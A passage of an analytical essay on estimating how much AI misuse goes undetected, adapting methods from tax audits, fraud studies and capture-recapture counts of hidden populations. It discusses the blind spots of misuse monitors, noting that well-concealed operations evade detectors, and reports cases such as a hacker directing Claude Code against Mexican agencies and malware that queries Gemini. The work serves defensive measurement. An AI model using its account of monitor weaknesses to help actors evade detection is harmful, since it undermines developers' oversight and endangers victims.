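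Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied this idea to IRS audits from 1982 and 1985. One equation in his model predicts how much a taxpayer evades, based on characteristics such as income and owning a business. Another predicts what fraction of the evasion the examiner finds. It includes a separate detection rate for each examiner who had handled at least 15 of the audits, 43 examiners in each year. On average, examiners found about half of the evasion. To estimate the total, he multiplied the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% intervals of roughly 1.5 to 2.4.

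He estimated that unpaid tax in 1987 totaled $83.7 billion, and the IRS, relying on the older multipliers, estimated $84.9 billion. Since the methods were so different, the agreement is some reason to trust both estimates.

But comparing examiners measures their relative detection rates much more reliably than their absolute ones. Feinstein warns that a lot of evasion with poor detection can look the same as a little evasion with good detection, and the same problem applies to caught misuse cases. His model in effect uses the best examiners as its benchmark, and their estimated detection rate ranges from about 75% to over 90% across versions of the model. The model also implied that examiners found a smaller share of exaggerated deductions than of hidden income, which he called troubling because deductions usually leave a paper trail.

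The IRS still uses the method. GAO reports that for 2014 to 2016 it raised the estimated tax that individuals avoided by underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. The benchmark is a hypothetical "best" examiner, so the adjustment leaves out anything that every examiner would miss. The method can also overestimate evasion. If the examiner who reports the most evasion is too suspicious, it treats the others' correct decisions as misses.

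The number of cases that every examiner misses can be substantial. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) looked at people who first disclosed offshore accounts during a US crackdown that began in 2008. Of these people, 187 had earlier been randomly audited, and auditors had flagged a failure to report foreign accounts in fewer than five cases. Auditors did not routinely check for this before tax year 2009, but among the 41 people audited after they started checking, they again flagged fewer than five. The samples are small and exclude anyone whom an audit had already forced to disclose their accounts.

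A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. The random audits implied that the 0.01% of taxpayers with the highest reported incomes evaded less than 0.05% of the tax they owed. Yet the IRS's ordinary audits, which covered only about 17% of this group each year, found evasion worth at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed. Guyton and colleagues suggest that rich people have more reason to pay for ways of hiding evasion that an ordinary audit won't detect.

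Random selection removes the bias in who gets examined, but the results are still biased if examiners recognize some kinds of misuse less often than others. An AI developer's reviewers will probably miss well-funded, careful actors more often, even in a random sample. The developer can measure part of this weakness by assigning accounts to reviewers at random, which would show how their catch rates compare, and by mixing in a few planted cases, which would show what share they catch. Feinstein similarly proposed giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to calibrate the rest.

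### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed about hidden fraud

A sudden rise in scrutiny can show how much people usually miss. In late 2001, an accounting scandal at the energy company Enron led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts closely. Journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also searching these companies for similar fraud.

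*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because this misconduct began before the Enron scandal, the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients that followed could expose it but could not have deterred it.

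The catch rate is the share of fraudulent companies that are caught. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and ordinary companies, dividing the share of ordinary companies caught by the share of former Andersen clients caught gives the ratio of the two groups' catch rates. If the new scrutiny also exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, their catch rate is 100% and the ratio equals the normal catch rate. For example, if 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients were caught, the normal catch rate would be one third.

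The researchers made this calculation for four kinds of misconduct:

| Evidence of misconduct | Estimated normal catch rate |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 47% |
| Enforcement by the US financial regulator | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. It combines only the first two rows, since new auditors were much better placed to find bad accounting than, say, a secret deal to fix prices. On that basis, about 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, roughly three times the share that was caught.

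The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients, which included Enron, were no more fraudulent than other companies. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of excess fraud among Andersen's clients on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed fraud from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny of Andersen's former clients had faded. If that scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, Andersen's former clients should have had a lower rate in those years.

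The other assumption, that the scrutiny exposed every fraud, is almost certainly false, so the researchers treat 33% as an upper bound. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the normal catch rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. The 33% figure is also too high because other companies faced closer attention after Enron, which probably raised their catch rate above its usual level.

The true catch rate could instead be above a third if some of the extra findings weren't real misconduct. The new auditors had an incentive to blame their predecessor, and may have corrected accounts that nobody would normally have bothered to correct. The researchers removed clerical errors, but they could not establish intent, and the lawsuits they counted ended in settlements without a verdict. I think the study is strong evidence that investigators normally miss a large share of corporate fraud.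 For estimating missed AI misuse, its design is more useful than the one-third figure, which is specific to big American companies around 2001 and shouldn't be carried over.

### Running a newer detector over old logs

An AI developer can increase scrutiny at any time by running this year's detector over last year's stored conversations. Suppose investigators review the accounts the new detector flags and confirm 100 operations, 40 of which the developer had caught last year. In that case, the developer probably caught at most 40% of last year's operations.

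Searching the same traffic twice has a big advantage over the Andersen study because the developer doesn't have to assume that two groups misbehave equally often. IRS officials told GAO that they can't test their estimates this way because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

"At most" depends on an assumption about the operations that the new detector misses. Let s be the share of all operations that the new search finds, and m the share of the remaining ones that the developer caught at the time. Then

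old catch rate = s × 40% + (1 − s) × m

If m is at most 40%, the old catch rate is too. For example, if s is 50% and m is 10%, the old catch rate is 25%. Assuming that m is at most 40% is often reasonable, since an operation that can hide from a better detector could probably hide from a worse one.

It fails if the developer originally caught some operations in ways that the new detector can't reproduce, such as following up a tip from a journalist. The developer can check by looking for all its old cases among the new results. Suppose it had caught 60 operations, and only 40 of them were among the 100 that the new search found. Adding the other 20 gives at least 120 operations, and the developer had caught half of those 120. Estimating how many operations both searches missed requires assumptions about how the searches overlap.

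Early bans can also make the 40% figure too low. An operation that the developer shut down on its second day left two days of logs, while one it missed might have left six months. The new detector has much more data on missed operations, so it will find them more easily than caught ones. Repeating the comparison with only the first week of each operation's logs would reduce the difference.

Investigators must confirm newly found operations as carefully as the ones already caught. If 20 of the 60 new ones turned out to be legitimate use, the developer would have caught 40 of 80 operations, or 50%, rather than 40 of 100. Even with no mistakes, chance gives the 40% estimate a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%.

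Other errors leave the upper limit valid but make it less informative. For example, the developer has probably trained the new detector on its old cases, so the detector will be especially good at finding them. That makes the old monitoring look better than it was. The developer could measure this effect by keeping some old cases out of the training data.

The developer should also calculate the figure separately for each level of concealment. Suppose 80 of the 100 operations were poorly concealed and the developer had caught 38 of them, while the other 20 were well concealed and it had caught 2. The upper limits are then about 48% and 10%, nearly a fivefold gap. The true gap is probably wider, because the new detector will also miss a larger share of the well-concealed operations.

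### Missing logs and private conversations

A developer can search only the logs it still has. It may delete ordinary conversations after a fixed period, and some business customers arrange for it to keep none. If it keeps flagged conversations longer than others, the surviving logs will overrepresent the operations it caught and make its past catch rate look too high. It could avoid this by setting aside a random sample of all traffic, under strict access rules, before the usual deletion date. That would not help with customers whose conversations it never stores.

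Privacy is a more serious objection to random review than to rescanning. If a random sample of a million conversations contains ten cases of misuse, the other 999,990 belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and some will have discussed their health, their marriage or their employer's secrets. Meta leaves private messages out of its prevalence estimates, and conversations with an AI model resemble private messages more than public posts. A developer can have software remove names and summarize each account's conversations before a person reviews them. But the summaries may omit the details that would have revealed someone who was careful to hide their misuse.

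Operations that use stolen keys, several accounts or several companies' models may look innocent even to a reviewer who has one account's full history. A newer detector can find some of these by linking accounts that behave alike. It can't find an operation whose only visible part is a few ordinary translations, because nothing in the developer's logs distinguishes those translations from honest work.

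## Estimating missed cases from the overlap between detectors

In the rescanning example, the original monitoring caught 60 operations, including 40 of the 100 that the newer detector found. If it also caught 40% of all operations, there were 150 in total. Together, the monitoring and the detector found 120, so both missed the other 30.

*Capture-recapture* estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two or more lists of its members. It doesn't require planting test cases or reading large numbers of harmless conversations. But it relies on assumptions that often fail for AI misuse, and it tends to undercount careful actors most.

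### Deriving the two-list estimate

Suppose N operations exist. The first detector catches n₁ of them, the second catches n₂, and m are on both lists. The second detector therefore catches a share m/n₁ of the first one's operations. If it catches the same share of all N operations, then n₂ = N × m/n₁. Solving for N gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, after Frederick Lincoln, who studied waterfowl, and C. G. J. Petersen, who studied fish. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains it using the example of fish in a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, and later catches another 100 and finds that 20 are marked. The second catch included a fifth of the marked fish, so it probably included a fifth of all the fish, and the pond holds about 500.

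The formula works badly when the overlap is small. If two detectors catch ten operations each and share two, the estimate is 50. If they shared only one, it would be 100, and if they shared three, it would be about 33. An overlap that is too small by chance raises the estimate much more than one that is too large lowers it, so the estimate is too high on average. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero.

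In 1951, Douglas Chapman proposed a version that reduces this problem:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With two shared operations, it gives a total of 39 instead of 50. With none, it gives 120, although a total based on no overlap is not very reliable.

### What can go wrong

Both formulas assume a fixed population, correct matching between the lists, independent lists and equal catchability (every operation is equally easy to catch). Each assumption could plausibly fail at an AI company.

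| Assumption | How it could fail | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed population | Operations start or stop between the two searches | Too high |
| Correct matching | Investigators count one operation as two | Too high |
| Independent lists | Investigators follow up the classifier's alerts | Too low |
| Independent lists | A ban after the first catch prevents the second | Too high |
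| Equal catchability | The same operations are hard for both detectors to catch | Too low |

Suppose 1,000 operations are running in the first half of a year and 1,000 in the second, with 500 running in both. One detector searches the first half and another searches the second. If each catches 50% of the operations running in its half and no operation is banned, each catches 500, and 125 are caught by both. The overlap gives an estimate of 2,000 operations for the year, but only 1,500 ran. The developer can avoid this error by having both detectors search the same period.

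Matching is harder for AI misuse than for marked fish because one operation can have many accounts. One detector might flag a few of the Alibaba-affiliated operation's 3,500 accounts while another flagged different ones. An investigator who didn't connect them would record two operations and no overlap. In the rescanning example, failing to match 10 of the 40 shared operations would raise the estimate from 150 to 200. Wrongly merging unrelated customers of an account reseller could lower the estimate. False positives usually raise it, because two detectors seldom make the same mistakes. Both lists should therefore contain only confirmed operations.

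### A second detector for the thousand operations

Unequal catchability is the hardest problem to fix. Suppose the developer in the thousand-operation example adds a second detector that, like the first, catches 50% of poorly concealed operations and 5% of well-concealed ones. Within each kind, whether one detector catches an operation is independent of whether the other does.

| | All operations | Each detector catches | Both catch | Both miss |
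|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly concealed | 900 | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| Well concealed | 100 | 5 | 0.25 on average | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 455 | about 225 | 315 |

The estimated total is 455 × 455 / 225.25, or 919 operations. Together the detectors catch about 685 distinct operations, so the developer would infer that they missed 234, but they missed 315. The inferred 234 is enough to account for all 225 of the missed operations that were poorly concealed, but only 9 of the 90 that were well concealed.

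An estimate of 919 is only 8% too low, but someone who wants to know about careful actors would learn almost nothing from it. The usual 95% interval, roughly 860 to 980, excludes the true total, so reporting it would give readers false confidence in the estimate.

The estimate is too low because an operation that one detector catches is more likely to be poorly concealed, and therefore easier for the other to catch. When both detectors have the same catch rate for each operation, the estimate is, on average, close to

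N × (average catch rate)² / (average of the squared catch rates)

The average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so unequal catch rates of this kind can only lower the estimate. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) proves this for large populations. In one of its examples, catch rates vary widely around an average of 11%. Two lists together contain 20% of the population, and the formula gives a total that is five-ninths of the true one. If there were 1,000 operations, the detectors would miss 800, but the formula would put the number missed at about 356.

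The estimate can instead be too high if the detectors have opposite strengths. Suppose the second detector caught 5% of the poorly concealed operations and 50% of the well-concealed ones. It would catch 95 operations, including 25 that the first detector also caught, so the estimate would be 1,729.

The formula works as long as one of the two detectors catches every kind of operation at the same rate. For example, a second detector that caught 20% of both kinds would find 200 operations, 91 of which the first had also caught. The estimate would then be 455 × 200 / 91 = 1,000, the correct total. The UK's 2011 census used a similar approach, comparing the census with a follow-up survey to estimate how many people the census had missed. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the follow-up survey is a random sample of accounts.

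### When one detector affects another

*Dependence between lists* means that a case's presence on one list changes its chance of being on another. An AI company's ordinary work creates a lot of this dependence.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally catchable operations and a classifier flags 400. Investigators, who start from those flags, confirm 60% of the flagged operations and find 10% of the rest through other leads. If the developer treats the classifier and the investigators as two detectors, their lists contain 400 and 300 operations and share 240. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500 operations. The developer knows of 460, so it would conclude that it has missed 40, when it has missed 540.

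Bans produce the opposite error. Suppose the investigators work independently of the classifier and would find 30% of all operations if there were no bans. The classifier catches 400 operations, and the resulting bans stop 300 of them before the investigators look. The investigators then find 30 of the 100 that remain and 180 of the 600 that the classifier missed. The two lists share only 30 operations, so the estimate is 2,800, while the true total is 1,000.

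A developer can remove the problem with bans by running both detectors over the same logs before acting on either result. It should also record what each detector found before the teams share leads, because sharing leads helps catch operations but makes it harder to estimate how many remain.

These steps don't make the detectors independent. Two classifiers trained on the same past cases will tend to miss the same new ones. The same reviewers may also confirm the cases on both lists. If so, an operation they can't recognize as misuse will appear on neither list, even if both detectors flag it.

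### Splitting the cases or adding more detectors

When some operations are easier to catch than others, the simplest remedy is to estimate the total for each kind separately. In the thousand-operation example, this gives the correct total of 900 for the poorly concealed operations. Each detector catches only about five of the 100 well-concealed ones, however, and there is a 78% chance that the two lists share none. Chapman's formula would then give an estimate of 35, or 17 if the lists shared one.

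About 4,000 well-concealed operations would have to exist for the two lists to share ten of them on average. Investigators would also have to judge correctly how well each caught operation was concealed. Even then, catch rates would vary within each kind of operation.

With three or more detectors, the developer can allow for some dependence. A *log-linear model* predicts how many operations appear on each combination of lists. It writes the logarithm of each number as a sum of terms, with one for each list and, where needed, one for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than independence would imply. To extend the pattern to operations on no list, the model has to assume something about how the lists interact. For three lists, the usual assumption is that the dependence between any two is the same whether or not an operation is on the third. Then

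missed = T × S₁ × S₂ × S₃ / (D₁₂ × D₁₃ × D₂₃)

where T is the number that all three caught, each S is the number that only one particular detector caught, and each D is the number that exactly two particular detectors caught.

Suppose the developer adds a third detector with the same catch rates as the other two. On average, T is 112.5, each S is 117.0 and each D is 112.7. The formula estimates 126 missed operations, but the detectors actually missed 198, of which 86 were well concealed. The estimated total is 928, barely better than the 919 from two detectors.

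In Binette and Steorts's calculations, adding a third list reduced the error considerably, but further lists made little difference. When about three quarters of the population was on no list, even moderate variation in catch rates could produce an estimate half the true total. They stress that the observed data can't test the assumption linking listed cases to unlisted ones, so a model can fit every observed overlap perfectly and still be wrong about how many cases are missing.

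Anne Chao published a more modest approach in 1987, which gives a minimum. If many operations were caught only once and few were caught twice, there were probably many that nobody caught. For k detectors, one version of her bound is

missed ≥ ((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of operations that exactly one detector caught and f₂ the number that exactly two caught. With the three detectors above, f₁ is 351 and f₂ is 338, so the minimum is about 121. The true number, 198, is higher, as it should be.

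With enough cases, this bound holds on average even when some operations are easier to catch than others, provided the detectors work independently on each operation and are equally good at catching it. The bound can fail if operations are usually banned after the first catch, because few will be caught again and the estimated minimum can then exceed the true number.

### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

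Researchers have tested these methods most publicly on victims of modern slavery, a term that covers forced labour and human trafficking. When the method uses several lists, they usually call it *multiple systems estimation*. Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the UK's interior ministry, used it to estimate that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The government used the figure in the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

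Silverman used five lists, from police, local authorities, other government bodies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and the public, which together named 2,744 known potential victims. Only 221 people were on more than one list, and the lists were clearly dependent. In his model, being known to a local authority multiplied a person's odds of being known to an NGO by about 4.6, perhaps because local authorities referred people to NGOs. People known to NGOs were less likely to be known to the other government bodies, which may reflect some NGOs' reluctance to share information.

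In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) argued that the estimate was far less certain than it appeared. Silverman had added terms for dependence between pairs of lists only if they were statistically significant, then calculated the interval as if he had chosen the model in advance. The critics generated 10,000 artificial data sets in which the true number of unseen victims was 8,432. His procedure's estimates averaged 12,193, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39% of the time.

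Including all the pairwise terms largely corrected the intervals in this test, but on the real data it widened the range for the total to about 6,200–20,800. Another standard way of choosing terms, which also allowed dependence among three lists, gave a range of 4,400–7,500, entirely below Silverman's. The critics also pointed out that several agencies might notice careless traffickers while none noticed competent ones, which is the same problem as concealment in AI misuse.

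In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) acknowledged that a small share of the possible models gave rather different answers, but found that a new method gave stable results on the data sets he examined. Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied to the critics in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*.

Binette and Steorts partially tested the method against known totals. For example, the local authorities' list contained 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers hid the 54 who were on no other list, then tried to estimate the total of 94 from the overlap between the remaining lists. They repeated this with 11 lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia. The method closest to Silverman's did fairly well. Its typical estimate was about 14% too low, and its intervals contained the true total about 90%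 of the time. An AI developer could run the same test by hiding one detector's list. But the test can make the method look more accurate than it is, because everyone in the test population was known to some agency, and the hardest people to find may be known to none.

The same researchers concluded that the narrow interval for the UK was due to chance. With a few more or fewer cases, it would have been about 4 to 12 times the number observed, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000 victims. I think the critics were right that the published range was much too narrow, because reasonable models support estimates from a few thousand victims to more than 30,000.

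Whitehead and colleagues suggested that governments instead track the number of known victims, allowing for known changes in detection. But according to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), referrals of potential victims rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024, which could reflect more slavery, better identification or both. An AI developer's rising count of caught cases is ambiguous in the same way.

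The Commissioner's review still recommends multiple systems estimation as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the overall number, though nobody has repeated it for the UK. The review comes from researchers at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, where Silverman has also worked, so its recommendation isn't fully independent. The review also asks the Home Office, which merges several referrals of the same person into one record, to keep each source separate. Doing the same would help AI developers, whatever they think of the method. A developer that records only the first detector to flag an operation loses the record of overlap it would need for an estimate.

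### Estimating harm as well as numbers

With an extra step, capture-recapture can estimate both the number of missed cases and the harm they caused. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, estimated both at once for deadly incidents at sea. They started with 1,562 recorded incidents from 2014 to 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. They sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, NGOs and the media.

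Their model divides incidents into hidden groups, each with its own chance of appearing on each list and its own pattern of deaths. A large fishing boat that capsizes near a rescue ship might belong to one group, and a rubber dinghy that sinks far from help to another. The model infers the groups from the data and uses them to estimate how many incidents are missing from every list and how many people died in them.

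| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,170–2,952 | 53–72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 31,922–41,413 | 62–81% |

The records cover a larger share of deaths than of incidents because small incidents are easier to miss. An incident with few deaths had a slightly over 60% chance of being recorded, compared with about 75% for a large one. Multiplying the number of missed incidents by the average deaths in recorded ones would therefore have overstated the deaths in the missed ones. For AI misuse, more harmful operations could instead be easier to miss, if well-concealed operations do the most harm.

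The estimates changed little when Zens and Sigman regrouped the sources or tried 243 other settings for the model's starting assumptions. But these checks can't show that the lists contain enough information to estimate the incidents missing from all of them. For example, a boat that sinks without survivors or witnesses may leave no trace for any source to report.

All four lists also came from one database, whose staff may not have recorded every source. Unrecorded overlap would make an estimate from the two-list formula too high, although Zens and Sigman expect incomplete recording to make theirs too low. News organisations that repeat official reports would also lower the estimate. An AI developer faces similar uncertainty if one investigation team decides which detections to enter in a case file.

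### Learning from repeat offenders

Capture-recapture can also work with a single detector if it catches the same actors more than once. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied this idea to 492 firms that the European Commission caught in cartels. Of these firms, 94 were repeat offenders.

Suppose the Commission catches a firm in the first and third of four years, but not in the second or fourth. The firm was evidently still catchable in the second year, so that year counts as a miss. The fourth year is ambiguous because the firm may have stopped colluding. If p is the yearly chance of capture and s is the chance that a firm stays catchable from one year to the next, the probability of this history after the first capture is

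s × (1 − p) × s × p × [(1 − s) + s × (1 − p)]

The bracketed part covers both explanations for the fourth year. Ormosi's model finds the values of p and s that best fit all the firms' histories together. It allows p to change from year to year and s to differ just after a capture.

The estimated chance of capture was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Ormosi later extended the data to 588 firms and the period to 2009. The published version, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2014), concludes that the authorities discover less than a fifth of firms that form cartels.

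This figure is an upper bound. Firms that the Commission never caught don't enter the calculation, and they are probably harder to catch. Large companies also push the figure up, since two divisions that collude separately can look like one repeat offender. However, the rate is yearly, so the share of cartels eventually caught can be higher. At a constant 15% a year, the authorities would have a 62% chance of catching a firm within six years.

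An AI developer could do something similar with actors who return after a ban. Bans are less of a problem for this method because it allows for a gap between captures. But the developer has to recognize the returning actor, and a careful one will come back with new accounts, new payment details and perhaps a different way of working. In Ormosi's data, only 29% of firms remained catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% in later years. The rest may have stopped breaking the law, closed down or learned to avoid detection, and the model can't separate these possibilities.

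### Which lists an AI developer could use

No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI misuse. The closest work may be a study of the internet addresses in reports of online child sexual exploitation, which Silverman describes in *Modern Slavery Research* as an ongoing project with Rowland Seymour. Addresses drop out of use when someone detects or blocks them, much as accounts do after a ban, so the project combines multiple systems estimation with a model of how addresses enter and leave use.

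AI developers already have sources that could supply lists of cases to compare. Anthropic finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Outside evidence could be especially useful because victims and security firms notice different things than a classifier does. Two automated detectors would be easier to compare, since both can search the same logs, but they are more likely to miss the same cases. Either way, the developer would need to record every way it could have found an operation.

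A random sample of accounts is the best second list in principle, because concealment doesn't affect which accounts enter it. Suppose monitoring has caught 455 operations, and reviewers examine a random sample of 20,000 of a million accounts and find 20 operations, each with one account. If monitoring had already caught 9 of those 20, or 45%, the estimated total would be about 1,000. With so few cases, the 95% interval would run from roughly 660 to 1,970. The estimate would be too low if well-concealed operations were hard to detect through both review and monitoring.

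Matches between developers could provide another list. Such matches do occur. OpenAI once recognized an actor in Anthropic's account of an influence operation as one it had already disrupted. But the simple formula would overestimate the total if many operations use only one company's models. Suppose 600 operations use only developer A, 600 use only developer B and 300 use both, and each developer catches 40% of the operations on its service. Each catches 360, including 48 that both catch. The formula gives 2,700 operations, when there are 1,500.

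A better use of the match is to measure one developer's catch rate. If A shares identifying details of its 360 caught operations, B can search its own logs for them. In this example, B would find that 120 of them had used its service and that it had caught 48 of those, or 40%. This works only if B made its catches before A shared anything, and if the details let B find every match. The comparison would miss actors who used a separate identity with each company, so the measured rate would probably overstate how often B catches careful actors.

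## Checking the record against evidence from outside the developer

Victims, police, journalists and security firms discover misuse without an AI developer's help. The developer can test its monitoring by searching its records for those cases and counting how many it had already caught. It can do the same with cases that another developer shares.

### How to run the check

The developer starts by choosing its outside sources, such as reports from certain security firms, and listing every operation they describe in a given year. If it chose operations one by one, its staff might favour those they remember catching.

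For each operation, investigators try to identify which model the actor used. They then search the developer's logs for anything that links an account to the operation, such as web addresses, passages of code or the text of published posts. If they find a match, they check whether the developer had caught the operation before hearing about it from outside. A refusal by the model or an automatic flag doesn't count as a catch.

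In this invented example, outsiders report 60 operations in a year:

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Used only other companies' models | 25 |
| Model unknown and no match in the logs | 10 |
| Matched in the logs, already caught | 10 |
| Matched in the logs, not yet caught | 15 |

The developer had already caught 10 of the 25 matched operations, so its estimated catch rate is 40%. With so few operations, the 95% interval runs from 21% to 61%.

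The ten unmatched operations make the catch rate more uncertain, because some of them may have used the developer's models through stolen keys or through accounts that investigators couldn't link to the outside report. If all ten did and monitoring missed them, the catch rate would be 10 out of 35, or 29%. If the developer had caught all ten but its case files lacked the details needed to recognize them, the rate would be 20 out of 35, or 57%.

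Investigators also need to know how each outsider learned of the operation. Suppose five of the ten caught operations were on the outside list only because the developer had told a security firm about them. Those five are no evidence of how well the developer's monitoring works, and without them the estimate falls to 5 out of 20, or 25%.

### Traces in malware

Some malware sends requests to an AI model while it runs, which can reveal the model and sometimes the account. The security firm ESET was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Google's Gemini. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with the next tap or swipe. Its operators can replace the Gemini keys remotely, so one copy may not lead investigators to every account. Google disabled the "assets" behind the activity but does not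 say whether it had noticed them before ESET's discovery.

The LAMEHUG malware gets new code from a language model during an attack. If malware like this uses an open-weight model hosted by another company, that company holds the logs and the model's developer may have none.

Far more often, attackers use AI to write the malware beforehand, and the finished program contains no link to a model, so analysts have to judge from its style whether a model helped write it. Google found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool to get past its two-step login. Their script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google has high confidence that a model helped them find and exploit the flaw. Google does not believe the model was Gemini and doesn't name another. Every other developer would have to search its own logs to find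 out whether it missed this operation.

The security firm Arctic Wolf looked for similar traces, including tutorial-style comments, emoji and web-search citations that authors had accidentally left in their code, and turned them into detection rules. Such rules are a sensible way to find AI-written malware, but they most easily find careless authors, who may also be the easiest for AI developers to catch.

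### The 405 malware samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI-related malware reaches real victims. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious files from its own analysis system, the file-scanning service VirusTotal and published research. It then searched records from computers running the company's security software and found only 12 of the files (3%).

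Most of the other 393 were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached. Some of the demonstrations could attack only the computer they ran on, and some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Counting each file as an operation would therefore greatly overestimate how much misuse developers had missed.

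Even the 12 files don't represent 12 operations. Seven were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, built within six days. Another was a fake recipe app that turned up at more than 50 organisations. At least one was in the collection only because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait.

The 3% figure is good evidence that public malware collections exaggerate the number of active threats, but much weaker evidence that AI-assisted attacks are rare. The collection could include only files that somebody had already connected with AI, so it left out malware whose authors had used a model without leaving recognizable traces. It also left out attacks in which an AI agent broke in with stolen passwords and ordinary tools.

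The records from customers' computers are also old. They cover December 2024 to June 2025, but Unit 42 didn't publish its analysis until August 2026. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations during the previous year. Some of that activity may have happened after Unit 42's records end.

Unit 42 reports that the company's products detected and blocked every malware sample sent to a customer. But this rate covers only malware that somebody had identified, so, like a detection rate based on caught cases, it leaves out anything that went unnoticed.

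### Attackers' own servers

The most revealing outside evidence comes from attackers' computers, which can contain the attackers' conversations with a model. In early 2026, the Israeli firm Gambit Security found such records from a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, and the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude could not complete a task or lacked information.

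Gambit told reporters it found publicly available evidence while testing new ways to observe hackers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that Gambit obtained the standing instructions, permissions file and project folder the hacker used with Claude Code. These files leave no doubt about which model the hacker used.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, but it has not disclosed whether it had already noticed the hacker. Claude had objected to some requests, including one to delete records of the hacker's activity, so there were at least some warning signs for Anthropic's systems to detect. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to misuse its models and that the models had refused. It thanked Gambit for getting in touch but did not say whether it had identified the attempts before then.

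Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) reports that nine agencies were compromised and that researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. If the attacker had protected those servers better, the break-ins might still have been discovered, but perhaps not Claude's role in them.

Check Point's researchers had a similar opportunity with VoidLink, malware that they watched an attacker develop. They used internal documents and code on the attacker's infrastructure to reconstruct how and when the attacker had used AI. Such finds depend on attackers leaving a server exposed or researchers already watching them. Police can also seize well-protected servers, so seizures could provide a less biased sample.

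### Victims' records and court files

A hacked organisation may have records of the commands an intruder ran and copies of the malware. These can show that someone broke in, but often not whether AI was involved. Some intruders work faster than any person could, which suggests automation but doesn't identify the model.

Google runs Gemini and also owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, so it can compare the AI developer's evidence of an attack with the victim's. Its threat reports draw on both. Whenever Mandiant finds signs of AI in an attack, Google could search Gemini's logs and record whether its monitoring had already caught the attacker. It has not published results from such a test, though it may have enough cases to run one.

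Victims' records miss attacks that victims never notice, admit or investigate. Gambit listed Mexico's electoral institute among the hacked agencies, but the institute said it had found no unauthorized access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. A developer that relied on those two bodies for outside reports would have had no reported attack to look for.

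Fraud victims are often easier to find because they have lost money. OpenAI banned accounts used in a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that offered to recover money people had lost to other scammers. The operators invented at least six law firms and impersonated the FBI's internet crime centre. The FBI warned the public about the scam in August 2025. OpenAI described it in February 2026 but did not say whether it had banned the accounts before or after the FBI's warning.

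Court files could be even more useful, because police often seize phones and computers that contain dated chat histories. No developer appears to have published a comparison of such files with its own logs. Trials take years, many suspects live where the police can't reach them, and prosecutors can usually prove fraud without showing which model wrote the messages.

### A Russian spy group in two sets of records

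An espionage case shows how hard it can be to tell who noticed first. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) describes hackers who took over Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues and sent guests to pages that offered malware disguised as software updates. Microsoft considers them part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

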